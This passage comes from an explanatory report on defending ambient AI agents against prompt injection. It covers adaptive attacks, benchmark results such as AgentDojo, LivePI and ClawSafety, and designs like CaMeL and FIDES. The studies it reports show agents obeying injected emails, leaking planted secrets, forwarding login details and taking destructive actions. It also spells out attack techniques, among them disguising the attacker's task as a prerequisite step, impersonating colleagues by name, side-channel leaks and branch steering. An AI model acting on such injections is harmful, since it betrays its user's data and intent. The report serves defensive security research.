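An agent could also ask its user before saving anything it learned from outside. None of these studies tested that with real people. The closest evidence comes from the July email study, in which the user asked the agent to report what it had checked and done. The share of attacks that fully succeeded on OpenClaw fell from 75 to 1.8 percent because the agent usually disclosed the attack.

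The agent still saved the memory in 68 percent of cases, and the memory still affected the later answer in 48 percent. The study counted these attacks as failures because an attentive user could have noticed the disclosure and deleted the note. The disclosure would not have helped a user who skimmed the reply. The request also doesn't help when a heartbeat ends without a reply.

Asking the user before each save would let them block it instead of learning about it afterwards, but an agent that runs 48 times a day could produce enough requests to cause approval fatigue. The request would also need to name the source, because a user who sees only "remember that 3.2.1 is the recommended version?" has little reason to refuse. If the request said that the advice came from an unknown forum member, the user might check it.

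An audit log takes less of the user's attention, since nobody has to read it until something goes wrong. If it recorded which run wrote each memory and what the agent had just read, a user who found one false claim could find and delete the other memories from the same source. None of the studies measured how well this works. OpenClaw keeps a run history for scheduled jobs, but that helps with a bad memory only if the memory is linked to the run that wrote it.

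## Models trained to ignore instructions in what they read

Model developers have mostly tried to train models to ignore instructions in untrusted text, whereas memory controls limit what an agent does after reading it. If this training worked reliably, it would be the most attractive defence available. Nobody would have to redesign the assistant, remove its tools or ask users for more approvals. The same training would cover emails, calendar titles, web pages, saved memories and any channels added later. It would also protect what the agent tells its user, which controls on tool calls can't do. For example, the model would not let a hidden line in a CV change the applicant's score. Each new release can also improve on the last, and users benefit as soon as their provider switches models.

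This training is difficult because an inbox assistant can't ignore every request it reads. A user whose standing instruction is "add meeting requests to my calendar" wants the agent to act on what strangers write. The model has to learn which requests the user would want it to act on, and a broad standing instruction leaves that unclear.

### Training, marking and screening

In adversarial training, developers collect or generate prompts that contain injections and train the model to carry on with the user's task. They hope a model trained on varied attacks will also resist new ones. StruQ, one published version, trains the model on prompts that use special delimiters to separate the instruction from the data.

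Marking needs no training. The software labels some of the text in the prompt and tells the model how to treat it, as OpenClaw does when it wraps outside content in markers. Spotlighting is a well-known example. Prompt Sandwiching instead repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so the request is the last thing the model reads.

A detector screens text before the agent acts on it. Some detectors are separate models, like the classifier that EchoLeak's email got past. Others are probes, small classifiers that read the agent's own internal state while it processes the text. Probes need little extra compute because they reuse computation the agent does anyway, and Anthropic runs them in many of its products, according to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026). A probe usually sends suspicious items to a slower check instead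 of blocking them.

Kale and Vishwanath found that the usual way of testing probes had made them look much better than they were. Standard probes could almost perfectly distinguish moments when an agent had just read an injection from other moments, but so could a simple formula that used only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts. When the researchers compared each attack with the same moment in a run without an injection, the classifier flagged a median of 59 percent of these harmless moments across six open models, in applications it had trained on. It also flagged 81 percent of ordinary instructions to people, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.

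Adding harmless examples that resemble attacks to the training data cut those figures to 17 and 33 percent, and the probe still caught 95 percent of the attacks that had fooled the agent. At its default setting, the improved probe caught only 58 percent of plain-text attacks in applications absent from its training data.

An inbox is full of instructions to people, so false alarms matter more there than in most places. If one message in a thousand is an attack and a detector flags 1 percent of harmless mail, the detector will raise about ten false alarms for every attack. A second model can check ten messages in seconds, but a user who gets ten false warnings for each real one will probably stop reading them.

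### AgentDojo, the standard test

Researchers usually measure these defences on a simulated workplace introduced in *AgentDojo* (2024), with 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. The agent works in a bank, a travel booking service, the team chat program Slack, or an office suite with email, calendar and files. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants unread emails summarized and forwarded to a team leader. The attacker places text inside a realistic email or file, and might want the agent to send calendar events to an outside server. After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts to see whether an email was sent or money moved, so the result doesn't depend on another model's judgement.

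The test measures both attack success rate and utility, so it is useful for comparing defences. But the injections are fixed, and the original paper described them as relatively simple. A defence can therefore score well by stopping just the attacks in the set.

### When the attacker adapts

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against attackers who knew the defence and could keep trying. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For most of the defences, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. Some guard against prompt injection, and others against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get around a model's rules.

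In their adaptive attacks, the attacker repeatedly proposes several injections, scores them by how the defended system responds, and uses the best ones to write the next batch. In one version, a language model rewrote the most successful candidates. In another, the researchers trained the attacking model on its scores. A third used the target model's internal calculations to choose words, but this was less dependable. The researchers also ran a contest in which more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand.

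Most of the defences failed more than 90 percent of the time. On AgentDojo, the benchmark's own attacks succeeded against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1 percent of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded against both more than 95 percent of the time. Contestants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. One successful injection presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request does little to stop this attack, because the model takes the extra step to fulfil that request.

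Narisetty and colleagues summarize results in which attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained against injections, succeeded 96 percent of the time. Two commercial detectors, PromptGuard and Model Armor, failed more than 90 percent of the time. The summary also covers another team's work on a detector that tracks the model's attention. That detector scored perfectly on standard benchmarks but missed 69 percent of attacks on a different test, and all of them once the attacker added separator characters.

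These results may not apply to a real inbox, for two reasons. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker plenty of computing power and feedback, because they were testing whether a defence could be beaten, not how difficult that would be. Someone emailing a stranger's assistant also normally sees neither its replies nor its scores. But an attacker can practise first, as Cato's researchers did on Copilot and the July email study did on a simulated assistant.

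The stronger objection is that Nasr and colleagues tested each defence alone, whereas a company can combine a trained model with marking and several detectors, so that an injection has to get past all of them. The experiments don't show how much harder that would be, although Microsoft's combination of defences did not stop ReLeak.

### Injection rates for recent models

Developers now test each major release for prompt injection. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that the safety report for Claude Fable 5.2 has a section on it, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one too. Published results suggest models have improved quickly.

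Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, built its Agent Red Teaming benchmark from a public contest with 1.8 million submissions. On this benchmark, a single attempt succeeded about 18 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 14 percent against Sonnet 4.6, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's figures. For Claude Mythos Preview, which followed in April 2026, the rate was 0.1 percent and stayed near zero after 100 attempts. Anthropic then reported that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark.

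Digital Applied (2026) also reports that adaptive attacks in coding tasks succeeded 0.41 percent of the time against Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09 percent against Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the next release, notes a further improvement against indirect injection. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol a score of 97.13 percent for resisting indirect injections and 99.99 percent for resisting direct ones. The indirect score is the relevant one for an agent that reads mail written by other people.

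These rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the companies. The tested models are also slightly older than Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, which may do better. The companies published most of these rates about their own products and chose which tests to run.

Greater general ability may not be enough to lower attack success rates. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as agents that type commands into a computer, with injections in files and program output. Attack success rates ranged from 3.2 to 41.9 percent. Models that scored higher on a general knowledge exam were only slightly more resistant (the correlation between exam score and attack success was −0.28). Anthropic's gains therefore probably come more from training against injections than from greater general ability.

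Nguyen and colleagues also tested defences on a set of cases where attacks often worked. Detectors designed for chat safety left the attack success rate at about 44 percent. Warnings and rules in the agent's prompt reduced it from 58.2 to 14.3 percent, but noticeably reduced utility for some models. The attacker did not adapt to those warnings, and Nasr and colleagues' results with other prompt-based defences suggest that an adaptive attacker would regain much of the lost success rate.

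### Tests on working assistants

Two studies from 2026 tested attacks on OpenClaw in more realistic settings than AgentDojo's. For *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) installed OpenClaw on a rented server and connected it to test accounts on Gmail and three chat services, and to a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. They wrote 169 attacks with five goals, such as forwarding a summary of the inbox to a stranger or turning off the firewall. A model judged whether each attack had succeeded, and the researchers also checked for effects such as sent emails and completed payments. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

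| Source of the injection | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.5 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Email | 50 | 2 | 20 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Local documents | 50 | 0 | 34 | 30 | 12 | 50 |
| Web tutorial | 50 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Code repository | 4 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| All | 169 | 10.7 | 27.2 | 29.6 | 16.6 | 27.8 |

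In the group chat attacks, a stranger in the group mentioned the agent and gave it undisguised instructions, and every model followed them every time. Zhao and colleagues traced this to OpenClaw, which passed messages from anyone in the group to the model under the same label as messages from its user. Training a model to ignore instructions in outside text doesn't help if the software presents that text as the user's own words. The labelling mistake accounted for 15 of the 18 attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.6.

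The email figures are encouraging by comparison, but they come from 50 cases per model, so the 2 percent for Opus 4.6 is a single successful attack. The researchers used ten fixed ways of presenting each goal and did not adapt them when a model resisted.

*CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates. Its 120 cases cover five professions, and each places the attack in a web page, a "skill" file (working instructions for the agent) or an email that seems to come from a trusted sender. The agent spent about 45 turns on ordinary work in a realistic set of files before it met the attack, and later wrote reports and emails in which it could leak data. The researchers ran three trials of each case and counted the majority result, for 2,520 trials in all. These are the percentages for OpenClaw.

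| Source of the injection | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Kimi K2.5 | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 20 | 37.5 | 45 | 52.5 | 60 |
| Email | 45 | 55 | 60 | 67.5 | 75 |
| Skill file | 55 | 72.5 | 77.5 | 82.5 | 90 |
| All | 40 | 55 | 60.8 | 67.5 | 75 |

LivePI and ClawSafety both tested Kimi K2.5 running in OpenClaw. Email attacks on it succeeded 6 percent of the time in LivePI and 60 percent in ClawSafety. The studies defined success differently and gave the attacker different goals, but a tenfold gap for the same model shows that a single injection rate is a poor predictor of whether the next attack will succeed.

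The way Wei and colleagues built their attacks probably explains much of the gap. They kept revising each email until it read like a routine request from a colleague. In a test with eight cases, Sonnet 4.6 leaked all 40 planted secrets when the workspace identified colleagues by name. When job titles replaced the names, it leaked 19, apparently because it could no longer match the sender to a known person. A personal assistant has the names of its user's colleagues, and an attacker may have them too.

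Long conversations also made agents easier to attack. In a sample of eight finance cases, the attack success rate against Sonnet 4.6 rose from 50 percent in ten-turn conversations to 77.5 percent in 64-turn conversations. For GPT-5.1 it rose from 75 to 95 percent. OpenClaw runs background checks in the main conversation by default, so the agent may often read a stranger's email in a long conversation. Running each check in a new session might therefore help the model resist injections as well as keep them out of the user's chat.

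Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded login details or carried out a destructive action, while GPT-5.1 did both in at least 60 percent of the relevant cases. Sonnet's failures were mostly leaks of other data, where the harmful step resembled the work the user had asked for.

Wei and colleagues also compared three web pages that looked alike and concerned similar data. The first told the agent to update a record, and Sonnet refused after checking other sources. The second gave a similar command, and Sonnet identified it as an injection but repeated the attacker's false value in its warning. The third only made a false statement that two values did not match, and Sonnet accepted the claim and included it in a report for a vice-president.

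Three cases can't establish a general rule, but the third page shows a limit of the whole approach, because it contained no instruction for a trained model to ignore. The same is true of the forum posts that put misleading information in OpenClaw's memory, and of a sales email marked "final notice".

### How repeated attempts add up

For an agent that reads all day, a low success rate per attempt is only part of the risk. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

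1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The expression in brackets is the chance that one attempt fails. Raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that all *n* attempts fail, and the attacker succeeds in every other case.

This formula's prediction for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, is close to Gray Swan's result at ten attempts but far too high at one hundred. Narisetty and colleagues quote success rates of 4.7 percent at one attempt, 33.6 percent at ten and 63.0 percent at one hundred. With *p* = 0.047, the formula predicts 38 percent at ten attempts and 99 percent at one hundred.

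The most likely explanation is that some cases were much harder to attack than others, and the 4.7 percent is an average over all of them. Attacks on the easy cases succeed within the first few attempts, which leaves the hard ones, so each further attempt is less likely to succeed than the average suggests. Attackers who learn from their failures would push the rate above the prediction, so the differences between cases must have been large enough to outweigh any such learning.

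One way to reproduce the figures is to assume that attacks never succeed in 37 percent of cases and that each attempt has a 7.5 percent chance of success in the other 63 percent.

| Attempts | Measured (%) | All cases equal (%) | Split into two groups (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 33.6 | 38 | 34 |
| 100 | 63.0 | 99 | 63 |

Real cases surely vary more smoothly than this, and other mixtures would fit about as well. But any mixture that fits must include a large group of cases that resisted almost every attack, and others that were easier to attack than average.

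The risk to an ambient agent can be lower or higher than the simple formula predicts, depending on the combination of assistant, task and attacker's goal. Some combinations may withstand a hundred attempts, but in the weaker group, an attacker who sent one email a day would have a 90 percent chance of success within a month. A user can't tell from the average rate which group their assistant is in, and neither can the attacker at first.

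An attacker with many targets can succeed by trying each one only once. At a success rate of 4.7 percent per attempt, sending one email to each of 1,000 similar assistants would compromise about 47 on average, even if some are much more vulnerable than others. At Mythos Preview's rate of 0.1 percent, the same mailing would compromise about one. Better models make mass attacks much less profitable, though they can't guarantee any one user's safety.

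An agent's risk grows with the number of attacks it reads, not the number of messages, so 200 harmless emails a day add none. Most people receive few injections, but someone with a public address and valuable data could receive many. If GPT-6 Sol's score means that 2.87 percent of attacks succeed, and each attempt is independent, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts. At 0.1 percent, that would take 693 attempts.

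### Agents that only read

Narisetty and colleagues found some evidence that passive reading may be safer per message. They ran Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on part of AgentDojo while testing Progent, a system that checks tool calls against rules outside the model. Without a defence, injections succeeded in 58 percent of the Slack cases, 19 percent of the banking cases and none of the office cases.

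Narisetty and colleagues checked that the injected text had reached the model. In one example, the user asked how many appointments there were on a certain day, and a calendar entry contained instructions to email a security code to a stranger and delete the original message. The model read the entry but only listed the appointments. In the office tasks, the user asked for information, while in the other two settings the agent had to send money or post messages. The researchers suggest that a model already taking actions is easily led to take another, while a model asked to summarize tends to keep summarizing.

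The evidence for this is thin. The experiment used only eight office tasks, and the model could carry out just three of the six attacker goals even when asked directly, which leaves 24 combinations in which an attack could have worked. Even if the true success rate were 12 percent, 24 independent trials would produce no successes about one time in twenty. The settings also differed in other ways besides whether the agent was acting, and a weak model may ignore an injection because it can't manage several steps at once.

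Other experiments suggest the opposite. EchoLeak and the calendar attacks began with requests for information, and both worked on commercial assistants. In the July email study, the attack worked more often in background runs than in runs a user had started. The agent was checking the inbox in both kinds of run, so the study doesn't compare reading with acting. But it does show that reading in the background gave no protection against an email written to attack the agent.

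Even if each message is less risky when the agent is only reading, the larger number of messages can cancel the benefit. Suppose an injection has a 2 percent chance of success when the agent is carrying out an action the user requested, and 0.2 percent when it is only reading. A user who occasionally asks for help might expose the agent to one attack a month, a monthly risk of 2 percent. An ambient agent that read 30 attacks that month would face a risk of 5.8 percent. When the chance per attack is small, the total risk is roughly that chance multiplied by the number of attacks, so a tenfold drop in the chance offsets only about a tenfold rise in the number.

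The advantage also depends on the agent having no task beyond the summary. A daily summary resembles the office tasks, but a standing instruction to add meetings, draft replies or deal with anything urgent makes the agent more like the banking and Slack agents, which were already taking actions when they read the injection. An attacker may also only want to change the summary, as with the false security notices in Copilot and Gemini. AgentDojo would not count that as a successful attack, because it checks for sent emails and moved money.

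## CaMeL: separating the planner from the reader

Training makes a model less likely to follow instructions in untrusted content, but developers can also design for the times when it does. In privilege separation, they split the system so that the model reading untrusted content has no tools and cannot take consequential actions. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is a leading privilege-separation design for AI agents.

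### Two models and a controller

CaMeL grew out of a design that Willison (2023) proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. The design uses two language models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and chooses actions, while the quarantined model reads untrusted content but has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, runs the tools and passes material between the models.

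If a user asks for a summary of their latest email, the privileged model instructs the controller to fetch it, and the controller stores the text under a name such as $VAR1. The privileged model then has the controller send $VAR1 to the quarantined model for summarizing. The controller stores the summary as $VAR2 and displays it to the user when the privileged model instructs it to. Instructions hidden in the email can spoil the summary, but they can't make the system send or delete anything, because the quarantined model has no tools and the privileged model, which does, receives only the variable names.

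Willison's one exception lets the quarantined model return a text's category from a fixed list, since the controller can check that the answer is on the list.

He called his solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model would undo the protection. An attacker could also use the displayed text to persuade the user to copy private data to a website.

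The DeepMind researchers later found another weakness. Willison's design protects the control flow (which steps run and in what order) but not the data flow (the values that pass from one step to the next). In their example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to find the notes, extract the address and the document's name, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model does the extracting, so anyone who can write in the notes may be able to make it return their own address. The assistant would then carry out the correct plan and send the document to the attacker.

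### From a request to a program

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison explains it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), using the example of a user who asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting.

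1. The privileged model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fetches the last email, has the quarantined model find Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time.
3. At the extraction step, the quarantined model reads the email and returns a value in the format the program specifies, in this case an email address.
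4. The interpreter attaches capabilities to every value. In CaMeL, these are tags that record where the value came from and who may read it. A value derived from other values inherits their tags, so Bob's address counts as untrusted because it came from an email.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the tool, the values passed to it and their tags. The policy then allows or blocks the call.

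In Willison's example, the policy always allows fetching an email but allows sending one only to a trusted address. If the address is unknown, the assistant can ask the user to approve it. This policy would stop the theft of Bob's document, unless the user approved the attacker's address.

The division also has a privacy benefit. Extracting an address is easier than planning, so a small quarantined model could run on the user's own computer while a company hosts the privileged model. That company would see the user's requests but not their mail.

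Someone has to write and maintain the security policies, and the DeepMind researchers list this as a limitation. Willison doubts that ordinary users can do it, because he finds security policies hard himself after two decades of working on application security. He hopes for good default settings instead.

CaMeL's policies also check only one call at a time, as *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) points out. If a rule requires approval before a certain step and the program never requests it, CaMeL detects the problem only on reaching that step, after using time and tokens on the earlier ones. CaMeLoT checks every path through the program before any of it runs. If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model receives a description of the path and tries to repair the program. For a standing instruction, this check could happen once, when the user sets it. However, CaMeLoT only approximates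 loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

### Trust and secrecy labels in FIDES

Microsoft researchers published a related system, FIDES, in May 2025 (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. An integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label marks it as public or secret, or lists who may read it.

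When the agent combines data, the result takes the stricter label. A summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both.

Software outside the model uses these labels to enforce two basic policies: the agent may take a consequential action only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision, and it may send data only to people allowed to read it. The second policy does not stop an injection from influencing the agent, but it limits what the attacker can gain.

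CaMeL's privileged model writes the whole program before the agent reads anything. In FIDES, the planning model chooses one step at a time and can see trusted results as they arrive. The software hides untrusted results in named variables, as Willison's controller does. The planner can read a variable's contents, but doing so makes the whole conversation untrusted. After reading a stranger's email, for example, FIDES can still report on it, but the first policy blocks any consequential action.

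FIDES has since moved beyond the research prototype. Microsoft (2026) added it to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature.

### Measured security and cost

CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks on AgentDojo, the simulated workplace, with OpenAI's o3, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. No attack within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, according to Narisetty and colleagues.

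The threat model leaves out text-only harms. It assumes that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, and that attackers control only some of the data.

A loss of seven percentage points is modest, but the loss varies with the task and the policies. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its utility on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Without those checks, CaMeL would still protect the control flow, but Bob's document could again go to the wrong address.

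Costa and colleagues found a similar pattern with FIDES. The table shows the percentage of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o agents completed when not under attack.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with labels and policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

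Labels alone made the ordinary agent nearly useless in Slack, because the first untrusted message it read blocked most of its remaining steps. Hiding untrusted text in variables restored some of the lost usefulness, and a stronger planner restored more. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68 percent of travel tasks, up from 41 percent.

Attackers succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent without policies and never against an agent with policies. The researchers reviewed AgentDojo's verdicts by hand to get these counts. They excluded attacks that only altered some text, as well as actions that the policies permitted, such as sending a Slack message without a link.

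### Side channels

CaMeL's developers also demonstrated side channels in their own system. A side channel reveals information indirectly, such as through whether or how often a program takes a certain step. For example, a program might open a public web page once for every hospital appointment in the user's calendar. The requests contain no private data, so a policy that checks their contents would allow them, but the website's owner could count the visits to learn how many appointments the user has. Narisetty and colleagues identify this as the problem of implicit flows, long familiar in computer security, in which secret data affects a decision and an outsider can observe the result.

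CaMeL's interpreter catches simple leaks. If a program sends an email only when a bank balance is above a threshold, the interpreter treats the sending itself as dependent on secret data and blocks it. Garby and colleagues found a way around this check.

Their program starts with two variables, A and B, both set to true. If the balance is above the threshold, the program sets A to false. If A is still true, it then sets B to false. If B is still true, it sends an email. When the balance is high, A becomes false, so the program never changes B and the email is sent. The interpreter labels a variable as secret only when a step that depends on secret data changes it, so B is still labelled public even though its value now reveals that the balance is high.

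Garby and colleagues found a second leak outside the interpreter. When a program fails, it is run again by a loop that CaMeL does not track. Whether a policy blocked the program can depend on secret data, so each run can reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question about that data. Twenty answers are enough to work out a six-digit login code.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that using Python makes strong guarantees harder to give. For example, an error can end a program at a point that depends on the data. The paper recommends a simpler language designed for security.

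These leaks are harder to exploit than an ordinary injection because a stranger can't write the program. The privileged model would have to write one with the right structure while carrying out an honest request. The leaks therefore weaken the claim of a guarantee more than everyday protection. But an ambient agent runs the same program many times a day, so an observer can learn more from it than from a single request.

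Costa and colleagues accept some leakage of this kind. An observer who can see which tools FIDES calls may learn a little about the secret data behind those choices. Preventing this completely would mean blocking almost every outward action after the agent had read anything secret, which would make an inbox assistant useless.

Garby and colleagues instead designed a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every value carries a label, and used the proof checker Lean to prove that its label tracking is sound. The proof does not rule out information leaking through whether a program finishes. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks.

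### "Add meeting requests to my calendar"

These experiments used one-off requests, but the same design can carry out a standing instruction. If a user told a CaMeL agent to "add meeting requests to my calendar", the privileged model might write a program like this simplified one:

```
for email in new_emails():
    if ask_reader("Does this request a meeting?", email, yes_or_no):
        event = ask_reader("Find the title, start and end.", email, details)
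        create_event(event)
```

`ask_reader` calls the quarantined model. The privileged model could write the program once, when the user sets the rule, and the interpreter could run it at every scheduled check. The table shows what the program fixes in advance and what the email's sender can still control.

| Step | Fixed by the program | Controlled by the sender |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch new mail | Which mailbox to read | How many emails arrive and what they contain |
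| Check for a meeting request | The question and the two possible answers | The answer |
| Extract the details | Which details to find | The title and the times |
| Create the event | Which tool to use | Whether this step runs |

Suppose an email tells the assistant to forward the user's invoices. The quarantined model may well try to obey, but it can return only a yes or no, followed by a title and two times. The program contains no step that forwards mail, and the email cannot add one, however cleverly the attacker words it.

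The rule is useful only if senders can set an event's title and time. A dishonest sender can use that control to fill the user's week with fake meetings, or to create an event titled "Call your bank" with a fraudulent phone number. Hidden content in an email could also make the quarantined model report a different time from the one the user would see.

Reading each email separately, as the program above does, also keeps an injection in one email from affecting how the model handles another. Costa and colleagues work through a similar request in which the quarantined model reads three emails together. An injection in one could make the model overlook a real meeting request in another, or copy text from someone else's email into the event's title. If the program then invited the attacker to the event, the attacker would receive that text in the invitation. FIDES' rule about who may read combined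 data would block the invitation, if the software enforced it.

The guarantee is weakest when the plan contains a conditional. The privileged model wrote both branches in advance, but the sender's email determines which one runs. A strict policy would let the agent create an event without the user's approval only if nothing untrusted had influenced that decision. Since nearly every meeting request comes from someone else, the user would have to approve almost every event, and the standing instruction would save little work. A looser policy would let the agent follow the instruction without approval, but anyone with the user's email address could then trigger it.

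Costa and colleagues choose the looser policy for their version. They acknowledge that it breaks their strict rule, but argue that a yes-or-no answer is unlikely to carry an injection into the planner. That is a good reason to think the sender can't take over the agent, but here the sender doesn't need to, because a "yes" is enough to put the event in the calendar.

The harm from a false "yes" depends on the action that follows. An unwanted calendar entry is a nuisance, but the user can delete it. A program for the rule "pay invoices that match an order" would have the same structure, and a false "yes" there could cost the user money. A policy could still check the recipient's account and the amount before the payment.

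The event's title came from a stranger but now sits in the user's own calendar, where another assistant may later follow instructions in it, as Gemini did when it switched on the boiler. To prevent this, the calendar would have to store the label with the event. Narisetty and colleagues say that all these systems underspecify how labels are first assigned, and warn that the deployed version of FIDES treats data as trusted if its label is forgotten.

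### When the email contains the task

For some requests, the privileged model can't write the program in advance. Suppose a manager emails a list of ten jobs and the user tells the assistant to do them. The steps are in the email, which the privileged model isn't allowed to read. It could write branches for a few likely jobs, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding a message, but it can't cover every job the email might contain. If it reads the email, a stranger's instructions can reach it in the same way.

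Labels face the same difficulty as training, because the user wants the agent to follow some instructions from other people. A label can separate these from an attacker's instructions only if it records whom the user trusts for which jobs. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks have the agent read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocked most of the resulting actions, as Costa and colleagues intended.

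They call a task data-dependent when the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads. By their count, about 43 percent of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks are data-dependent, but only 5 percent of its office tasks are. The office results may therefore make these designs look more suitable for an ambient agent than they are. An agent can plan in advance for a request like "summarize my mail", but nearly every step of "deal with anything urgent" depends on the incoming mail.

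*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, an agent that extends FIDES by telling the planner which policies apply, so that it can avoid steps that would need approval. Before opening an untrusted email, Prudentia can ask the user to endorse it. If the user agrees, the email counts as trusted and the agent can do all ten jobs. Without the endorsement, the user would have to approve each job separately.

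The researchers also object to comparisons between a defended agent that never asks for help and an undefended one that runs every action unchecked. Many products ask for approval before risky actions, so the researchers counted how many approvals each design would need. The table shows their results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini.

| Agent | Approvals needed in completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approvals (%) |
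|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3 |
| Adds labels and policies | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1 |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1 |

With the newer o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 compared with 36.8) but completed slightly fewer tasks overall (73.2 percent compared with 75.7). By this measure, labels reduce the user's work, because the user has to approve an action only when the software can't establish that it is safe.

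The experiment involved no real users and assumed that a person would approve every harmless request and stop every attack, whereas the studies of approval requests found that people often approve actions they should refuse. A mistaken endorsement can also do more harm than mistakenly approving a single action, because endorsing an email that contains a hidden instruction removes the check on everything the agent does because of it. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the request to future work, but suggest that it show where the data came from, using labels that an attacker can't alter.

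### Agents that operate a computer

CaMeL's first tests used tools with clear names and purposes, such as "send email". *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to agents that look at screenshots and control the mouse and keyboard. These agents normally look at the screen before every step, but a privileged model that did so could read an injection there.

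CaMeL-NOVA, a version of CaMeL, has the privileged model write a plan that covers everything it expects might appear on the screen. While the plan runs, a quarantined model describes the screen, and another call checks the description against a prediction, such as whether a cookie banner is visible. The result determines which prepared branch runs next. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo.

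The researchers tested the design on OSWorld, a set of ordinary computer tasks, and report that it keeps up to 57 percent of a leading model's performance. That figure counts tasks completed in at least one of five attempts. The protected version completed 62 of the 109 automatically scored tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do unprotected. On the first attempt it completed 31, or 28 percent. The lower figure matters more for an agent that works unattended, because choosing the successful attempt out of five requires some way to recognize it.

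The abstract also reports a 19 percent improvement for small open models. One of these models, UI-TARS, scored 24.4 percent without protection and 29.0 percent with it, but the protected version was allowed three attempts. When both versions get one attempt, the protected version scores 22 percent, slightly below the unprotected one.

CaMeL-NOVA used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it sent the whole history to the planner again at every step.

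Injected text could not add a step to the plan, but attackers could still influence which of the plan's existing branches ran. Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering". In one attack, they put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan already had a step for dismissing such notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and opened the attacker's website. In another, they altered an advertisement's pixels so that the quarantined model returned the wrong place to click.

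The calendar rule has the same weakness, but a policy can check what "create event" will do. "Click here" could log in, delete a file or open a malicious site, depending on what is on the screen. The researchers therefore left out CaMeL's policies and tried two other checks. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code stopped the fake notice in simple advertisements but not in more elaborate ones. Asking a second model to confirm each click failed against the altered pixels, even at a setting that raised many false alarms, and brought total token use to 6.57 times the undefended agent's.

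### Several agents working together

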